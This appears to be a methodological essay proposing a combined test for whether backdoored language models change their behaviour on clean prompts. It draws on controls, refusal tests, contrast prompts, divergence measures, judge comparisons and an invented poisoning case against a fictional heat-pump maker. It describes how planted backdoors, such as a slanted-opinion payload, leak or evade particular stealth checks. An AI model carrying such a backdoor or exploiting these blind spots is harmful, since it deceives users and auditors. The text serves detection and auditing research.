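Researchers already use most parts of a better test, but usually only one or two at a time. Matched clean models, general benchmarks, refusal tests and contrast prompts each appear in at least some backdoor papers. Three other parts are standard in statistics or related research but are still proposals for backdoor papers: training several clean models to see how much they differ, deciding in advance how much performance loss to tolerate, and asking a judge to tell the models' answers apart. Combining all seven parts in one test is also a proposal.

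### The claim and the controls

A paper should first state which stealth claim it is making. It may claim that people would adopt the backdoored model, that the model's clean behaviour is unchanged, or that no feasible test could expose the backdoor. Khilar calls a backdoor stealthy if it does not change clean accuracy, but unchanged accuracy supports only the claim that people would adopt the model.

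Different measures of stealth can disagree even for image classifiers. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) ranked backdoored classifiers by several measures. Among measures of different kinds, the closest agreement was between some that examine a classifier's internal features and some that examine its parameters. Their rankings correlated at only 0.35, and at 0.29 after the researchers excluded weak backdoors. An attack that passes one test of stealth can therefore fail another, so a claim of stealth has to name the test.

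The next step is to train several matched clean models with different random seeds, because a single control cannot show how much clean models vary. Five models give ten pairs to compare. A backdoored model has changed noticeably only if it differs from the clean models by more than they differ from one another.

Pallakonda and colleagues compared their models' internal activations on 500 prompts without the trigger. The poisoned 8B model's activations were 1.20 times as far from the base model's as the clean model's were. At 4B the ratio was only 1.04, and because they had only one clean run, they could not tell whether this was ordinary variation. The same doubt applies to the 8B ratio, though less strongly.

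### Benchmarks, refusals and contrast prompts

Next, the test should include general benchmarks, with a realistic equivalence margin that the researcher sets before seeing the results. If two clean models often differ by 3 points, no single backdoored model will reliably stay within 1 point of a clean one, so a researcher who wants a 1-point margin will have to compare averages over several models of each kind.

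Refusal tests should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, with a separate score for each, whatever the payload.

Contrast prompts are most useful at several distances from the trigger. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors in adapters, small add-on files that fine-tune a model for a particular task. One backdoor made a chatbot write negatively about Joe Biden. They scored other people's names by their distance in meaning from his, from 0 for Biden to 1 for Henry Kissinger, the most distant. Kamala Harris was at 0.28, Barack Obama at 0.35, George W. Bush at 0.68 and Elon Musk at 0.88. Across their backdoors, the payload generally appeared less often as the distance from the trigger grew.

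Their results also show that a text-quality score can reveal little about such leaks. They used MAUVE, which compares a model's text with reference text on a scale from 0 to 1. The clean chatbot scored 0.83, a simple attack that continued training the adapter on poisoned data scored 0.81, and their own method scored 0.82. Despite the similar scores, the attacks leaked at very different rates. With the simple attack, the payload appeared on 86% of prompts about Biden and 78% of prompts that lacked the trigger, so it hardly depended on the trigger. With their method, the rates were 78% and 35%, so the payload leaked less than half as often.

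Reporting the payload rate at each distance would be better than reporting one average, because two backdoors with the same average can leak at different distances. Prompts about Biden's party or policies could also fill the gap in the scale between Biden and Harris.

### Comparing probabilities

All of these tests look for changes that the researcher thought to check. Comparing the two models' next-token probabilities can reveal others. If *P* is the clean model's distribution over the next token and *Q* the backdoored model's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

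D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(token) × log(*P*(token) / *Q*(token))

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the models agree exactly, and otherwise positive.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, an ordinary word and the first word of the payload. The clean model gives the payload word a probability of 0.0001 and the backdoored model gives it 0.01. With natural logarithms,

D(clean ‖ backdoored) = 0.9999 × log(0.9999/0.99) + 0.0001 × log(0.0001/0.01) ≈ 0.0095

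The payload word has become 100 times as likely, but the divergence is small because the formula weights each token by its probability in the clean model. Swapping the two models gives 0.036, almost four times as much. Researchers looking for traces of a payload should therefore report the divergence in both directions.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) measured divergence in the first direction, with a tolerance of 0.01. One backdoor altered about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.8 billion parameters. On eight fixed prompts, the backdoored model's average divergence from the original was 0.000015, and the most likely next token never changed. But the two-token example would also have passed, and eight prompts cover very little of what people ask. Tanveer states that the check is not an equivalence test.

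The measurement also covered only the prompts. Measuring divergence along the clean model's replies would be more informative about behaviour, because it would show where the backdoored model was likely to continue differently or stop sooner.

A fixed tolerance can be too loose for one model and too strict for another. Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice with the same settings and different seeds. The divergence between the two clean models averaged 0.057 and was at least 0.030 on every prompt, so either would have failed the 0.01 tolerance when compared with the other. The divergence between the base model and a fine-tuned one was 0.86, about 15 times as large. If a backdoor is planted by fine-tuning, comparing the backdoored model with the base model would therefore mostly measure the effect of fine-tuning. The divergences among matched clean models are a better guide for setting the tolerance.

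An average over the whole vocabulary can also hide a change in the probabilities of a few tokens. Chen and colleagues add a narrower measure, the average rise in the probability of backdoor-related tokens on prompts without the exact trigger. Whoever built the backdoor can easily calculate this, but an auditor would have to guess which tokens to include.

### Telling the answers apart

Another approach is to hide which model wrote each answer and ask a judge to guess. The judge can be a person, a language model or a classifier trained on other answers from the two models. If each model wrote half of the answers, guessing at random gives 50% accuracy. The best possible judge would achieve

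accuracy = 1/2 + distance(*P*, *Q*)/2

where *P* and *Q* are now distributions over whole replies, and the distance is again the largest gap in probability for any set of replies. If a perfect judge scored 50%, the models would behave identically on those prompts. When a real judge scores 50%, it only means that this judge found no difference. Researchers should first check that the judge can detect a known change, for example in a model that they have deliberately made slightly colder.

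Small differences per token can add up to something a judge could notice. An average divergence of 0.001 per token comes to 0.2 over a 200-token reply. By Pinsker's inequality, that limits even a perfect judge to about 66% accuracy on single replies. The actual accuracy could be much lower, and it takes about 4,900 answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 52% accuracy from guessing.

Two clean models may also be easy to tell apart, so the judge needs the same control as every other test. A stronger design, proposed here, would train a classifier on answers from four backdoored and four clean models, then test it on a fifth model of each kind. The classifier could then succeed only by detecting a feature that the backdoored models share.

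Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a related test for checking whether a model has changed since its last evaluation. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring tool gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier answers to tell the two sets of scores apart. The test then bets on the network's ability to do the same for the next answers:

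new stake = old stake × (1 + *f*(score of old model) − *f*(score of new model)) / exp(*ε*)

Here *f* is the network's output and *ε* is the largest change the auditor will tolerate. The stake starts at 1. If the models differ by no more than *ε*, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore keep adding prompts and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

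Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B in stages and compared each stage with the original. Even for the stages closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs, each using up to 2,000 answers. When they compared the original with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of five groups of ordinary tasks. With a strict tolerance, the test flagged all five copies every time, and one differed more from the original in toxicity than a model tuned to refuse less. These flags were correct because the copies had changed, so a backdoor study would have to use the test to compare the backdoored model with a matched clean model.

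Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors. This limitation matters less for clean performance, where the aim is to measure ordinary behaviour and the researcher can choose prompts close to the trigger. A bigger one is that the test uses only the scores, so it would miss a change in tone that left toxicity the same.

### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. An attacker poisons a chat model so that it criticises Norvane, an imaginary maker of heat pumps, whenever a user asks about the company. The attack resembles the one Yan and colleagues used against OpenAI. Suppose the poisoning also causes four changes on clean prompts, compared with several matched clean models. The table shows which tests would probably detect them.

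| Change on clean prompts | Multiple-choice benchmark | Refusal tests | Contrast prompts about rivals | Divergence on ordinary text | Judge comparing ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answers about rival companies rise from 6% to 11% | No | No | Yes, with enough prompts | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Refusals of harmless questions about suing a company rise from 4% to 10% | No | Only if the test includes such questions | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
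| Ordinary replies become 10% shorter | No | No | Only if someone records length | Yes, if measured along replies | Probably |
| The word "faulty" becomes ten times as likely but still almost never appears | No | No | No | Yes, if measured for that word | No |

The benchmark alone would miss all four changes. It could still support the claim that the model had kept its knowledge, and perhaps that people who choose models by benchmark would adopt it.

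The contrast test needs about 485 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the change in answers about rivals. Yan and colleagues used 200 for each contrast topic, so reaching 485 would require combining prompts about several rivals. Detecting the change in refusals takes about 280 suitable prompts. A standard over-refusal test might contain no prompts about lawsuits, in which case it would miss the change regardless of its size. These figures don't account for variation between training runs.

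Someone who knew about the attack could easily choose these tests, because rival companies and complaints are obvious topics to test. The shorter replies are harder to anticipate, which is a good reason to include at least one broad comparison of the models' answers.

### False alarms, cost and missing controls

No test can cover every behaviour, so none can show that all clean behaviour is unchanged. The payload is the best guide to which behaviours matter. Hughes and colleagues assume that a defender knows what kind of misbehaviour to worry about, and a researcher who built the backdoor also knows the trigger. If the payload is a slanted opinion, the main tests should cover related subjects. For an agent that runs commands, they should cover which files, websites and permissions its commands use. Researchers can then list the behaviours they tested and claim that they found no meaningful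 change in them.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then needs about 1.9 times as many prompts to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same change.

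The number of trained models sets a stricter limit on the number of tests. Ten models can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. If the poison had no effect, each division would be equally likely to be the real one, so even the most extreme result would have a two-sided p-value of 2/252, or 0.8%. At the 5% level, that is low enough for a Bonferroni correction over six tests but not seven. Methods that assume a particular distribution of scores can support more tests, but five runs of each kind are too few to check that assumption. It seems better to name up to six main tests in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

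To support a claim that the models are equivalent on every test, the backdoored model has to pass all of the tests. Adding more tests doesn't make a false claim of equivalence more likely, so no correction for multiple testing is necessary. But it does make a model that really is equivalent more likely to fail at least one test by chance. If such a model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time. The individual tests therefore need to be larger.

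False alarms can make a test useless for approving models. Among 22 models, Tanveer's backdoor scanner labelled four of the five backdoored ones as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. But it also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious, so that label doesn't help a company decide which models to accept.

The test requires a moderate amount of compute for small fine-tuned models. Training and benchmarking five clean and five poisoned models would take about 100 GPU-hours, based on Pallakonda and colleagues' figures. Measuring divergence adds little, since each model only has to process existing text. Repeating the experiments of Hu and colleagues would take far more compute because they trained every model from scratch. Repeating only the later training stages would take less, but it would miss any variation from the initial training.

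Outside auditors often have no matched clean model. A public repository could train one if the publisher disclosed the data and the training method, but Pallakonda and colleagues warn that a publisher can misstate the method. They have not tested how much error their comparison tolerates. A control trained from a false description could make a clean model look poisoned or a poisoned one look clean.

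An auditor without a control can still make weaker claims, such as that a model refuses fewer harmful requests than its public base model. This may be reason enough to reject the model, but it doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor. For example, when *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compared backdoored models only with their base model, a high rank for the trigger and a set of words associated with refusals both looked like detections. Controls trained on the same prompts with normal answers showed that neither result was evidence of a backdoor.

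Users can also check what an agent does without comparing it with another model. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor examines each command before it runs. It caught every copy of the one payload they used and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless commands. Such monitoring could prevent harm, but it doesn't test whether the agent's ordinary behaviour has changed.

### Adaptive stress tests

Pallakonda and colleagues also call for a test that puts a model under stress instead of measuring its average performance. Testers would vary the context, the available tools and the sampling temperature, and search harder wherever the model's behaviour began to shift. They would judge the model by its actions and also read its written reasoning. Pallakonda and colleagues have not built such a test and describe how to build one as an open question.

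An adaptive test could find weaknesses that a fixed set of prompts would miss, such as a backdoor that responds to part of its trigger. It would also make false alarms more likely, because a long search through unusual conditions will probably find something odd in any model. The researcher would have to run the same search on clean models, with the same number of attempts, and confirm each finding on new prompts. Richter and colleagues' betting method might help with confirmation because it lets an auditor stop at any time, but their experiments did not include an adaptive search for prompts.
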